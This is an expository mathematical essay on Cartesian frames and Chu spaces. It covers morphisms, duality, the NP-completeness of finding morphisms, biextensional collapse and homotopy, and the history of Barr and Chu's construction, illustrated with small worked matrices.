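H and K have the same ensurable sets, as the theorem implies when there are morphisms in both directions. The converse fails, as a small search problem shows. A prize is in one of two boxes, and the agent opens one box. The only worlds are "found" and "not found".

| | prize on the left | prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| open left | found | not found |
| open right | not found | found |

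Neither row lies within a single world, so the searcher can ensure only the whole of W. The same holds for a bystander with one option and two columns, "found" and "not found", who watches whether the prize turns up. There is a morphism from the bystander's frame to the searcher's. It sends the bystander's option to "open left", the column with the prize on the left to "found", and the column with the prize on the right to "not found". There is no morphism from the searcher's frame to the bystander's. It would have to send both of the searcher's rows to the bystander's only row, which requires a column in which both boxes give the same result, and the searcher's frame has no such column. The searcher can therefore do something that the bystander cannot, even though both can ensure only W.

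A theorem from logic identifies the difference. In 2000 the logician Johan van Benthem characterised the first-order statements about a two-valued matrix that survive every morphism. These are statements that combine facts about single cells by means of "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". As Parente explains, a statement survives every morphism exactly when it is equivalent to one that uses "there is" only for rows, "for every" only for columns, and "not" only for basic facts such as the content of a cell. Ensurability has this form: there is a row such that, for every column, the cell lies in S. (For a larger W, one first merges the worlds into "in S" and "not in S", which leaves the morphisms intact.)

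Morphisms also preserve the statement "there are two rows such that, for every column, at least one of them leads to the prize". It is true of the searcher and false of the bystander, so there is no morphism from the searcher to the bystander. Morphisms thus preserve facts about how options complement one another, whereas ensurable sets record only what each option achieves alone. Parente also proves that if g reaches every row of D, the preserved statements may use "for every" for rows as well.

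The search frame is also a good place to see how demanding the adjointness condition is. There are four functions from a two-element set to a two-element set, so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs could be morphisms from the frame to itself. The agent finds the prize exactly when the two options name the same side, so the condition becomes

a = h(f) if and only if g(a) = f.

Suppose g sends both options to "open left". If the prize is on the left, g(a) = f for both values of a, so h(f) would have to equal both left and right. A g that always opens the right-hand box fails for the same reason. This eliminates eight of the sixteen pairs. If g leaves the boxes as they are, the condition requires h to do the same, and if g swaps them, h must too. Only two pairs remain, the identity and the double swap, and both only relabel the boxes.

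Each g has at most one partner because the search frame is biextensional, meaning that it has no identical rows and no identical columns. *Bifinite Chu Spaces* (2009) notes that g and h determine each other between such frames. If (g, h) and (g, h′) are both morphisms, then a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f = a · h′(f) for every a. The columns h(f) and h′(f) therefore have identical entries, so in a biextensional frame they are the same column. In frames with duplicate rows or columns, morphisms can differ without affecting the resulting world, and the notion of *homotopic* morphisms covers such differences.

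### The dual

Every frame has a *dual*, which exchanges the agent and the environment. The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. The matrix is transposed, and taking the dual twice restores the original frame. The dual of the blind frame, for example, has the weather as its agent:

| | carry | don't carry |
|---|---|---|
| rain | ur | nr |
| sun | us | ns |

Duality reverses morphisms. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C*. The function h: F → E is the forward one here, because F and E contain the agent options of the duals, and g is the backward one. The equation is the same with its two sides swapped. Duality also reverses the order of composition, so Chu(W) is isomorphic to its opposite. If both functions in a morphism ran forward, exchanging agent and environment would not reverse the arrows.

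Applying the theorem on guarantees to the dual frames shows that if there is a morphism from C to D, the environment of C can ensure every set that the environment of D can ensure. Going from C to D, the agent therefore never becomes weaker and the environment never becomes stronger. For example, the morphism from the blind frame to the sighted frame becomes a morphism from the sighted frame's dual to the blind frame's dual, so the weather is no stronger against a walker who looks out of the window. It is strictly weaker, because a morphism between the duals in the other direction would give a morphism from the sighted frame to the blind frame, and none exists. Yet the weather can ensure the same sets in both frames, namely {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and their supersets.

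*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, notes a trade-off between what a frame can ensure and what its dual can prevent. If the agent has a row entirely in S, the environment cannot have a column entirely outside S, because the row and the column share a cell. Sometimes neither exists, as in the search frame, where the searcher cannot ensure that the prize is found and the hider cannot prevent it.

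The meaning of the dual depends on what the columns represent. If they are an opponent's options, the dual is the same game from the opponent's side. If they represent the agent's uncertainty, Garrabrant thinks duality may be doing something weird. It turns the "could" in "I could carry an umbrella" into the "could" in "it could rain", and the question "What will I do?" into "What game am I playing?" If one adds probabilities, duality swaps a player's deliberate randomisation over rows with a probability distribution over columns.

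In the student's frame, deciding not to cheat deletes a row, and learning that the teacher is demanding deletes a column. Transposing the matrix turns one kind of deletion into the other. It also reverses the morphisms, so deleting a row weakens the agent while deleting a column strengthens it. In the handshake, H and K are both their own transposes, so duality converts the morphism from H to K into the morphism from K to H. The environment's promise and the agent's commitment are therefore the same operation with the roles of agent and environment swapped.

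### How hard it is to find a morphism

For small frames, one can try every pair of functions, but there are |B|^|A| × |E|^|F| pairs, which soon becomes too many to check. The hard part is finding one of the two functions, because it can then be used to find the other. If h is known, one can find g row by row by searching, for each a, for a row of D whose entry in every column f is a · h(f). Likewise, if g is known, one can find h column by column.

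In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant writes that he knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) defines a problem as NP-hard if every problem in NP can be transformed into it, and as NP-complete if it is also in NP. The transformation must be quick in the same sense. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem can be solved quickly on all inputs.

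The comments under Garrabrant's post do not discuss the conjecture, but it has a short proof if W may grow with the frames. The problem is in NP because checking a given pair (g, h) takes only |A| × |F| comparisons. To prove that it is NP-hard, it is enough to transform a known NP-complete problem into it, and graph 3-colouring is a convenient choice. A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and 3-colouring asks whether each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

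Given a graph, we can build two frames, C and D. The environment options of C are all pairs of a vertex and a colour, and those of D are the vertices. A backward function from D to C therefore assigns a vertex and a colour to every vertex. The rows must force this function to be a proper colouring.

- C has a *vertex row*, whose entry in column (v, c) is v. D has a matching vertex row, whose entry in column v is v.
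- C has one row for each edge. In a column (v, c) where v is an end of the edge, the entry records the edge and the colour c. In all other columns it is the symbol *.
- D has six rows for each edge, one for each way to give its two ends different colours. The entry at each end records the edge and the colour there, and all other entries are *.

Here is the frame C for a graph with two vertices, u and v, and one edge between them. The entries omit the edge's name because there is only one edge.

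| | (u, 1) | (u, 2) | (u, 3) | (v, 1) | (v, 2) | (v, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertex row | u | u | u | v | v | v |
| edge row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The frame D has two columns, u and v. Its vertex row is (u, v), and its six edge rows are (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 1), and (3, 2).

Suppose that (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. Every entry in the vertex row of C is the name of a vertex, so g must send this row to the vertex row of D, the only row of D with that property. The adjointness condition then requires h(v) to be a pair whose vertex is v, so h(v) = (v, c(v)) for some colour c(v), and h defines a colouring c of the graph. Now take an edge between u and v. In its row of C, the entry in column h(u) names the edge and the colour c(u), and the entry in column h(v) names the edge and the colour c(v). Only the six rows for this edge in D contain its name, so g must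 send the edge row to one of them. The two colours differ in each of these six rows, so c(u) ≠ c(v) and the colouring is proper.

Conversely, a proper colouring c yields a morphism. Let h(v) = (v, c(v)), send the vertex row to the vertex row, and send each edge's row to the row of D with the colours that c gives to the edge's ends. So a morphism from C to D exists exactly when the graph has a proper 3-colouring. Each proper colouring corresponds to exactly one morphism, so there are six for the graph with a single edge.

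For a graph with n vertices and m edges, C has m + 1 rows and 3n columns, D has 6m + 1 rows and n columns, and n + 3m + 1 worlds suffice, so the construction has polynomial size. A fast algorithm for deciding whether morphisms exist would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-colouring. This proves Garrabrant's conjecture for finite frames written out as matrices, with W as part of the input. It does not cover frames over a fixed set of worlds, because the construction uses worlds as labels for the vertices and edges, so larger graphs need more worlds.

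The nearest published result seems to be about two-valued tables, which record which objects (rows) have which attributes (columns). An extent is the set of all objects that share some given attributes. A scale-measure is a function from the objects of one table to those of another such that the preimage of every extent is an extent. Hirth, Stumme and colleagues (2023) prove in *Ordinal Motifs in Lattices* that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a scale-measure that reaches every object of the second table, by reduction from the problem of finding a copy of one graph inside another. A scale-measure is like the forward half of a morphism in that the preimages of certain sets of rows must be sets of the same kind. But extents include intersections of columns as well as the columns themselves, and without the requirement to reach every object, a constant function would always work.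 Garrabrant's morphisms need not reach every row, so the result does not settle the case of two worlds.

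## Biextensional equivalence and collapse

Suppose the driver's map shows the highway twice, once by number and once by name. Her matrix then has two rows with 5 in every column. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that such rows are the same act for the agent, since their outcomes match in every column. Likewise, two columns with identical entries are the same environment option. Biextensional equivalence is a notion of sameness for frames that ignores these duplicates.

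### Isomorphism

The strictest useful notion of sameness does not ignore them. A morphism (g, h) from C to D is an *isomorphism* if g and h are both bijections, and we write C ≅ D if there is one. This agrees with the general definition of an isomorphism as an arrow with an inverse. If g and h are bijections, take any agent option b of D and any environment option e of C, and let a = g⁻¹(b) and f = h⁻¹(e). The condition a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f then becomes

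g⁻¹(b) · e = b ⋆ h⁻¹(e),

so (g⁻¹, h⁻¹) is a morphism from D to C. Conversely, if (g, h) has an inverse, then so does each of its two functions.

A bijective g is not enough. For example, a continuous function can match the points of two spaces one to one without having a continuous inverse. When the spaces are represented as matrices of points and open sets, the function's backward half misses some of the open sets of its domain.

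Isomorphic frames differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns. The driver's frame with two highway rows is not isomorphic to the one with a single highway row, because no bijection matches three rows with two.

### Merging rows and columns

Two agent options a₀ and a₁ of a frame C = (A, E, ·) are *equivalent*, written a₀ ∼ a₁, if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e in E. Two environment options e₀ and e₁ are equivalent if a · e₀ = a · e₁ for every a in A. A frame is *biextensional* if no two distinct options are equivalent.

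Let â be the set of all agent options equivalent to a, and let Â be the collection of these sets. Define ê and Ê in the same way for the environment. The *biextensional collapse* of C is the frame Ĉ with agent options Â and environment options Ê, in which the pair (â, ê) leads to the world a · e.

This definition picks members a and e to describe a cell that belongs to their classes, so we have to check that other members would give the same world. If a₀ ∼ a₁ and e₀ ∼ e₁, then

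a₀ · e₀ = a₁ · e₀ = a₁ · e₁.

The first equality holds because the rows are equivalent, and the second because the columns are. The collapse is also biextensional. If two classes of rows are different, their members differ in some column e of C, so the classes differ in column ê of Ĉ. The argument for columns is the same.

Merging identical rows first gives the same result as merging identical columns first. Deleting a copy of a row never makes two different columns identical, because columns that differ in the deleted row also differ in the copy that remains. The order can matter for Chu spaces made from objects other than sets. *The separated extensional Chu category* (Barr, 1998) gives an example with Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limit points.

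In *Biextensional Equivalence*, the third post of his series, Garrabrant gives two frames with three rows and three columns. The first is:

| | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| a₂ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

The second is:

| | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| b₁ | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| b₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

They are not isomorphic, since w₁ fills four cells of the first and only one cell of the second. In the first frame, a₂ is a copy of a₀ and e₂ is a copy of e₁. In the second, b₂ is a copy of b₀ and f₂ is a copy of f₀. Deleting the copies leaves w₀, w₁ above w₂, w₃ in the first case and w₂, w₃ above w₀, w₁ in the second. These differ only in the order of the rows, so both frames collapse to

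| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | w₀ | w₁ |
| bottom | w₂ | w₃ |

Frames C and D are *biextensionally equivalent*, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic. According to a reply under Garrabrant's post, this means that one can turn either matrix into the other by copying rows and columns and deleting copies. Neither operation adds or removes a world, so equivalent frames have the same image.

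### Homotopy

Garrabrant also defines the same relation using morphisms, without referring to duplicates. He finds this definition easier to use in categorical proofs, while the collapse is easier to compute from a matrix. The morphism definition takes its terms from topology, where two maps are homotopic if the first can be continuously deformed into the second.

Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are *homotopic* if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. The middle frame of a morphism, in which options a of C and f of D lead to the world a · h(f), makes the meaning clearer. Two morphisms are homotopic exactly when they produce the same middle frame. If (g₀, h₁) is a morphism, then

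a · h₀(f) = g₀(a) ⋆ f = a · h₁(f)

for all a and f, so the middle frames agree. If the middle frames agree, then g₀(a) ⋆ f = a · h₀(f) = a · h₁(f), so (g₀, h₁) is a morphism. It follows that homotopy is an equivalence relation, and that it makes no difference which function we take from which morphism.

In the search problem with two boxes, the identity and the double swap are not homotopic, because the identity produces the search frame itself and the double swap produces a frame with "found" and "not found" exchanged. In the first 3 × 3 frame above, however, exchanging a₀ and a₂ while leaving the columns alone is a morphism homotopic to the identity.

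Composition respects homotopy. Let (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) be homotopic morphisms from C to D, and let (j₀, k₀) and (j₁, k₁) be homotopic morphisms from D to a third frame. Then (g₀, h₁) and (j₀, k₁) are morphisms by definition, so their composite (j₀ ∘ g₀, h₁ ∘ k₁) is also a morphism. Hence (j₀ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ k₀) and (j₁ ∘ g₁, h₁ ∘ k₁) are homotopic.

C and D are *homotopy equivalent* if two morphisms, φ: C → D and ψ: D → C, undo each other up to homotopy. This means that both composites, ψ ∘ φ and φ ∘ ψ, are homotopic to the identities on their respective frames. Isomorphism is stronger, because it requires the composites to equal the identities. The handshake frame H and the one-cell frame K have morphisms in both directions but are not homotopy equivalent. Every composite from H through K and back has a middle frame that contains only w₀, whereas the middle frame of the identity on H also contains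 w₁.

### Why the two definitions agree

The proof that frames are homotopy equivalent exactly when their collapses are isomorphic has three steps.

Every frame C is homotopy equivalent to its collapse Ĉ. For a morphism (g, h) from C to Ĉ, let g send each a to its class â, and let h send each class of columns to one of its members. Any member works, because columns in the same class have the same entries. For a morphism (j, k) from Ĉ to C, let j send each class of rows to one of its members, and let k send each e to its class ê. Both pairs satisfy the adjointness condition because both sides of it equal the world a · e.

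Going from Ĉ to C and back gives the identity, since picking a member of a class and then taking its class returns the same class. Going from C to Ĉ and back gives (j ∘ g, h ∘ k), which may replace an option by a duplicate. To show that this is homotopic to the identity, we need (j ∘ g, id_E) to be a morphism, which means that

a · e = j(g(a)) · e

for all a and e. This holds because j(g(a)) is equivalent to a.

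The second step is to show that homotopic morphisms between biextensional frames are equal. If (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) are homotopic morphisms from C to D, then g₀(a) and g₁(a) have the same entries in every column of D, and h₀(f) and h₁(f) have the same entries in every row of C. Since D has no duplicate rows and C has no duplicate columns, the morphisms are equal. If two biextensional frames are homotopy equivalent, the composites of φ and ψ are homotopic to the identities and therefore equal to them, so the frames are isomorphic.

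The last step uses the transitivity of homotopy equivalence, which holds because if we compose morphisms out along a chain and back, the inner pair is homotopic to an identity and can be dropped, and then so can the outer pair. Each frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse, so if C and D are homotopy equivalent, their collapses Ĉ and D̂ are too, and by the second step Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ and D̂ are isomorphic, they are homotopy equivalent, and by transitivity so are C and D.

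### What kind of operation the collapse is

The collapse acts on morphisms as well as on frames. Manzouri (2018), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, proves this for all Chu spaces. Given a morphism (g, h) from C to D, send the class of a to the class of g(a), and the class of f to the class of h(f). If a ∼ a′, then for every f,

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) = a′ · h(f) = g(a′) ⋆ f,

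so g(a) ∼ g(a′), and the forward function does not depend on the member chosen. The backward function works the same way. The new pair inherits the adjointness condition from the old one, and the construction preserves identities and composites. The collapse is therefore a functor from Chu(W) to the category of biextensional frames.

Two morphisms from C to D are homotopic exactly when the collapse functor sends them to the same morphism. They are homotopic if and only if their forward functions g₀ and g₁ satisfy g₀(a) ∼ g₁(a) for every a, which means that the forward functions agree after the collapse. Between biextensional frames, the forward function determines the backward one, so the collapsed morphisms are equal.

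A reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether the collapse has a universal property, like those that define products and coproducts, since there seemed to be no obvious morphism in either direction between a frame C and its collapse Ĉ. The answer was to think of the collapse as a reflector. A subcategory is *reflective* if each object C has an arrow to some object R of the subcategory, and every arrow from C to an object of the subcategory factors through R in exactly one way. The reader objected that the function from A to Â is clear, but a morphism also needs a function from Ê to E, which has to pick a member of each class, with no natural way to choose. The person replying conceded that the reader might be right, but argued that the definition requires the arrow from C to R only to exist, not to be unique.

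There is no natural family of morphisms from frames to their collapses. In category theory, a family of such morphisms, one for each frame, is *natural* if it is compatible with every morphism between frames. Let P be the frame with one row and two columns, both containing the world w. Its collapse has a single cell containing w, so a morphism from P to its collapse has to select one of P's two columns. Swapping the columns is a morphism from P to itself, and it becomes the identity after the collapse. Compatibility would therefore require the swap to leave the selected column in place, but the swap moves both columns.

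The same example shows that no other construction gives a reflector. If P had a reflection R, then P and R would have the same number of morphisms to each biextensional frame. P has two morphisms to the one-cell frame whose entry is w, one for each column of P. R would have at most one, because a biextensional frame has at most one column whose entries are all w. P therefore has no reflection.

The reader also proposed a repair, based on a result that Barr had proved in greater generality in 1998. Merging only the rows gives a natural morphism from C to the frame with options Â and E, since the backward function can be the identity on E. This morphism is universal because, if D has no duplicate rows, any morphism from C to D sends equivalent rows to the same row and so factors uniquely through the merged frame. Frames without duplicate rows therefore form a reflective subcategory.

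Merging only the columns gives a natural morphism in the opposite direction, from the frame with options A and environments Ê to C. Its forward function is the identity on A, and its backward function sends each column to its class. Every morphism to C from a frame without duplicate columns factors through this morphism in exactly one way, so frames without duplicate columns are *coreflective*, which is the reflective property with the arrows reversed. The full collapse Ĉ merges both rows and columns. C and Ĉ each have a natural morphism to the frame with options Â and environments E, but composing these into a morphism between C and Ĉ would require reversing one of them.

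Manzouri lists the two quotient maps, from A to Â and from E to Ê, as a morphism from a frame to its collapse, but such a morphism needs a map from Ê to E. The proof that the collapse is a functor does not depend on this error. In *Big Toy Models*, Abramsky (2009) avoids the problem by starting from Chu spaces with no duplicate columns. The collapse then only merges duplicate rows, and it is a reflector within that smaller category.

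For infinite frames, picking a member from each equivalence class requires the axiom of choice, which allows such a choice for any infinite collection of non-empty sets. The proof that C is homotopy equivalent to Ĉ uses this axiom, though the definition by collapses does not.

### The walker who thinks of red or green

Garrabrant's reason for adopting this notion of sameness is philosophical. He imagines a walker with two unrelated choices: which colour to think of, and whether to go for a walk or stay at home. The environment is either safe or has bears. One frame for the situation has eight worlds:

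| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | w₀ | w₁ |
| green, walk | w₂ | w₃ |
| red, home | w₄ | w₅ |
| red, walk | w₆ | w₇ |

Here w₀ and w₄ differ only in the walker's thoughts. Another frame uses worlds that do not record thoughts:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | w₈ | w₉ |
| green, walk | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |
| red, home | w₈ | w₉ |
| red, walk | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

The first frame is already biextensional. The second collapses to two rows, "home" and "walk". The two frames are not equivalent to each other, because they have no world in common. (Getting from the first to the second involves a less detailed set of worlds, which is a separate operation.)

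If the colour matters, we can include it in the worlds. Otherwise, the four labels in the second frame, such as "green, home", include a distinction that has no effect on which world in W results. Garrabrant concludes that we can be "less realist about possible agents and possible environments" and care only about differences between worlds. This suits a theory in which no division into agent and environment is the true one, since different divisions share the same worlds.

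Collapse keeps two options separate if their outcomes differ in at least one column, even if they match in the others. The sighted walker's policies "don't carry" and "carry only if it rains" remain separate rows because they differ in the rain. If we delete the rain column, they become duplicates, and the four policies collapse to two.

In a well-known case from physics, merging identical rows gives the right answer. Abramsky writes a quantum system as a Chu space whose rows are the non-zero vectors of a Hilbert space, the vector space in which quantum theory represents states. The columns are yes-or-no questions about the system, and each cell holds the probability of "yes". The columns are all different, but two vectors have identical rows exactly when one is a complex multiple of the other. The collapse merges each vector with its multiples, so differences in length, which have no physical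 meaning, disappear without a separate rule. The resulting classes are what physicists already regard as the pure states of the system.

The example works well because the questions include everything one could measure. With a less complete set of columns, different physical states would also have merged. The same holds for the walker. Someone who is less realist about options has to encode every difference worth keeping in W or in the columns, so which differences are real becomes a question about the choice of worlds.

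### What duplicates are good for

The collapse discards the number of copies of each row and column. Ensurable sets do not depend on this number, but some decision rules do. Suppose the driver knows nothing about the weather and gives every column the same probability. With one column each for rain, clouds and sun, the seaside road is worth (1 + 5 + 7)/3 ≈ 4.3 on average, so she takes the highway, which is worth 5. If she instead distinguishes three kinds of sunshine that are all worth 7 on the seaside road, the new frame is biextensionally equivalent to the first, but the seaside road's average rises to (1 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 7)/5 = 5.4, so she takes that road.

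One can take this as an objection to equal probabilities rather than to the collapse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz required that a rule for choosing under ignorance yield the same choices after what Maskin calls "deletion of repetitious states", and equal weighting violates this. On their view, the collapse removes only what a rational agent with no information should ignore.

If the driver does have probabilities for the columns, one can add them when columns merge. Two columns with probability 1/4 each become one column with probability 1/2, and the expected value of every row stays the same. But the morphisms that make C and Ĉ equivalent do not preserve the column probabilities in both directions. The backward function from Ê to E sends the merged column to one of the two originals, which then receives the whole 1/2 while the other receives nothing, although the probabilities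 of the worlds stay the same. A theory of frames with probabilities would therefore need a new definition of equivalence, perhaps one that allows the backward function to be random.

Duplicates can also matter later. Say that two of the driver's sunny columns differ in whether a fair is blocking the country road. As long as she knows only the seaside road and the highway, these columns are identical. When she discovers the country road, they no longer are, since the new row has different entries in them. If she has already merged the columns, her frame has a single cell where it now needs two. The collapse is therefore safe for a fixed set of options, and less so for an agent who may discover new ones. (Garrabrant's standard operations for combining frames do respect equivalence, but adding an arbitrary row is not one of them.)

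### The smallest frames

The frames with at most one row or at most one column are easy to list up to equivalence. Garrabrant takes their names from linear logic. Here S is any set of possible worlds.

| Frame | Agent options | Environment options | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_S | one | one for each world in S | ⊥_S |
| ⊥_S | one for each world in S | one | 1_S |
| ⊤ | one | none | 0 |
| 0 | none | one | ⊤ |
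| null | none | none | null |

In 1_S and ⊥_S, each world in S is the option that leads to it. When S = W, Garrabrant writes them as 1 and ⊥. When S is empty, 1_S is ⊤ and ⊥_S is 0.

To see that the list is complete, take a frame with exactly one row. Two of its columns are duplicates if they contain the same world, so the collapse is 1_S, with one column for each world in the image S. By the transposed argument, a frame with exactly one column collapses to ⊥_S. If a frame has columns but no rows, its columns are all duplicates because there is no row in which they could differ, so they merge into one and the frame collapses to 0. Likewise, a frame with rows but no columns collapses to ⊤, and a frame with neither is null. The frames 0, ⊤ and null all have an empty image, but no two are equivalent, so the image alone does not determine a frame even in these cases.

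The four umbrella worlds give 16 frames 1_S and 16 frames ⊥_S. The four single-cell frames appear in both lists because each has one row and one column. Adding null gives 16 + 16 − 4 + 1 = 29 frames. The bystander's frame is 1, and the frame that treats walker and weather as one agent is ⊥.

Garrabrant describes 1 as a powerless, all-knowing agent and ⊥ as an all-powerful one. The agent of 1 can observe every set of worlds, but only because observing means being able to combine two options into a third, and this agent has only one option. In his interpretation of the restricted frames 1_S and ⊥_S, the environment of 1_S has promised to bring about a world in S, and the agent of ⊥_S has made the same promise. A smaller S therefore makes the agent of 1_S stronger and the agent of ⊥_S weaker.

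⊤ and 0 are at the ends of these two scales. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that 0 is initial and ⊤ is terminal in Chu(W). A morphism from 0 to any frame C consists of a function from the empty set to A and a function from E to a one-element set. Exactly one of each exists, and the adjointness condition holds because 0 has no agent options for which it could fail. Duality gives the result for ⊤. On the strength reading, ⊤ is therefore at least as strong as every other agent, including ⊥, which can choose any world it likes. The agent of ⊤ has no such choice, but it can ensure even the empty set because its frame has no columns.

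The frame null is comparable to very few frames. A morphism from null to C requires a function from E to the empty set, which exists only if C has no columns. A morphism from C to null exists only if C has no rows.

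## The Chu construction and star-autonomous categories

The names 1 and ⊥ come from the Chu construction, which builds the category of frames from the category of sets and provides the duality between agent and environment. Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu developed it in the 1970s for purposes unrelated to agents.

### From pairs of vector spaces to Chu spaces

In 1975 Barr began a sabbatical in Zürich, looking for categories in which every object has a dual made up of the maps from it into one fixed object. Finite-dimensional vector spaces are the standard example. The dual of a space is the space of linear functions from it to the scalars, and taking the dual twice gives back the original space, up to isomorphism. This fails in infinite dimensions. In *The Chu Construction* (2006), a history of the idea, Barr recalls that he had an elaborate theory but only a handful of examples,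 most of them built by ad hoc methods.

Barr found a better method in books on infinite-dimensional spaces. They often use a *pair*, which consists of two vector spaces and a map that assigns a number to any two vectors, one from each space. George Mackey had defined such pairs in his thesis, published in 1945. Exchanging the two spaces gives the dual pair, and exchanging them again restores the original. Barr noticed that his reasoning about pairs used no special property of vector spaces. Chu needed a master's project, so Barr asked him to check the details of the general version. The result became an appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph on star-autonomous categories.

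Barr then more or less forgot the idea. Interest revived in 1987 because of Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, in which a proof may not freely repeat or discard its premises. Star-autonomous categories are models of a large part of this logic, and Chu's appendix gave an easy way to construct them. De Paiva and Pratt (2006) trace the later history in their *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher studied the case of sets in 1991 and connected it with games. From 1992 Vineet Gupta and Vaughan Pratt used it to model concurrent processes. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman rediscovered the same object in 1997 in a theory of information flow.

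In 1995, Pratt proposed a Cartesian interpretation of Chu spaces that addresses Descartes's problem of how mind and body interact. The rows are body, the columns are mind, and the matrix is the mechanism by which they interact. De Paiva and Pratt consider the topic perhaps better suited to philosophers than to programmers.

### Closed and star-autonomous categories

The construction starts from a *closed symmetric monoidal category*. The definition adds three things to a category.

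- It is *monoidal* if it has an operation ⊗, called the tensor, that combines any two objects (and any two arrows), and a unit object I. Up to isomorphism, (X ⊗ Y) ⊗ Z is the same as X ⊗ (Y ⊗ Z), and both I ⊗ X and X ⊗ I are the same as X. Further conditions ensure that different ways of moving the brackets agree.
- It is *symmetric* if X ⊗ Y is also isomorphic to Y ⊗ X, in a way that satisfies similar conditions.
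- It is *closed* if any two objects Y and Z have an object of maps Y ⊸ Z, such that arrows from X ⊗ Y to Z correspond one to one, and naturally, to arrows from X to Y ⊸ Z.

In **Set**, the tensor is the product X × Y, the unit is a one-element set, and Y ⊸ Z is the set of functions from Y to Z. The correspondence in the last condition is what programmers call currying, which turns a function of two variables x and y into a function that takes x and returns a function of y.

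For a fixed object ⊥, let X* denote X ⊸ ⊥. When X and ⊥ are sets, each x in X defines an element of X** that sends a map f from X to ⊥ to its value f(x). This gives a function from X to X**, and every closed symmetric monoidal category has a corresponding arrow. The category is *star-autonomous* if, for some ⊥, this arrow is an isomorphism for every X. Such a ⊥ is called a *dualizing object*.

No choice of the set ⊥ makes **Set** star-autonomous. If ⊥ has n elements and X has one, then X* has n elements and X** has nⁿ, which equals 1 only if n is 0 or 1. In both of those cases, X** also has one element when X has two. An infinite ⊥ also fails on the one-element set. The Chu construction fixes this by enlarging the category so that every object has a dual.

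### The general construction

Let **V** be a closed symmetric monoidal category and k any object in it. An object of Chu(**V**, k) is a triple (X, X′, r), where r is an arrow from X ⊗ X′ to k. An arrow from (X, X′, r) to (Y, Y′, s) is a pair g: X → Y and h: Y′ → X′ such that applying h and then r gives the same arrow from X ⊗ Y′ to k as applying g and then s. The dual of (X, X′, r) is (X′, X, r), with the inputs of r exchanged.

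The tensor and the object of maps are harder to find. Barr guessed half of each and derived the rest. For objects C = (X, X′, r) and D = (Y, Y′, s), he guessed that the first part of C ⊸ D should represent the arrows from C to D, and that the first part of C ⊗ D should be X ⊗ Y. In any star-autonomous category, C ⊗ D is isomorphic to (C ⊸ D*)*, so the second part of C ⊸ D has to be X ⊗ Y′, and the second part of C ⊗ D has to represent the arrows from C to D*.

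Representing arrows by an object of **V** requires *pullbacks*. In **Set**, the pullback of two functions p: P → R and q: Q → R is the set of pairs (x, y) with p(x) = q(y). In general, a pullback is an object with arrows to P and Q that agree in R, and every other such object maps to it in exactly one compatible way. An arrow from C to D consists of a map from X to Y and a map from Y′ to X′ that induce the same map from X ⊗ Y′ to k. So the object representing these arrows is the pullback of X ⊸ Y and Y′ ⊸ X′ over (X ⊗ Y′) ⊸ k.

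The unit of Chu(**V**, k) is (I, k) and the dualizing object is (k, I). In both, the map into k is the isomorphism that removes I. The object k can be any object of **V**, even one that is not dualizing there.

Barr, in *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic* (1991), points out a gap in Chu's original proof, which relied on a forthcoming theorem by Szabo about which diagrams commute. The paper never appeared, and others later questioned Szabo's claims. Barr gives two repairs. One uses a more general theorem by Jay. The other assumes that any two different arrows A → B remain different when composed with some arrow I → A, where I is the unit. The gap does not affect frames because sets satisfy this assumption. Their unit is a one-element set, functions from it correspond to elements, and two functions are equal if they agree on every element.

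### Frames as the case of sets

If **V** is **Set** and k is the set W of possible worlds, the construction gives Garrabrant's definitions. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆).

| In Chu(**V**, k) | With sets and k = W |
|---|---|
| object (X, X′, r) | agent options A, environment options E, evaluation map A × E → W |
| arrow (g, h) | functions g: A → B and h: F → E with a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f |
| dual | transposed matrix, C* |
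| C ⊸ D | a row for each morphism from C to D, a column for each pair (a, f) |
| C ⊗ D | a row for each pair (a, b), a column for each morphism from C to D* |
| unit (I, k) | 1, with one row and a column for each world |
| dualizing object (k, I) | ⊥, with a row for each world and one column |

The pullback is the adjointness condition turned into a set. For the driver's old frame C and her new frame D, it contains just the two morphisms. So C ⊸ D has two rows, and it has 2 × 3 = 6 columns, one for each old road with each kind of weather. The row for the obvious morphism reads 1, 5, 7, 5, 5, 5, and the row for the odd one contains only 5s. (For frames, the tensor describes two agents acting as a team.)

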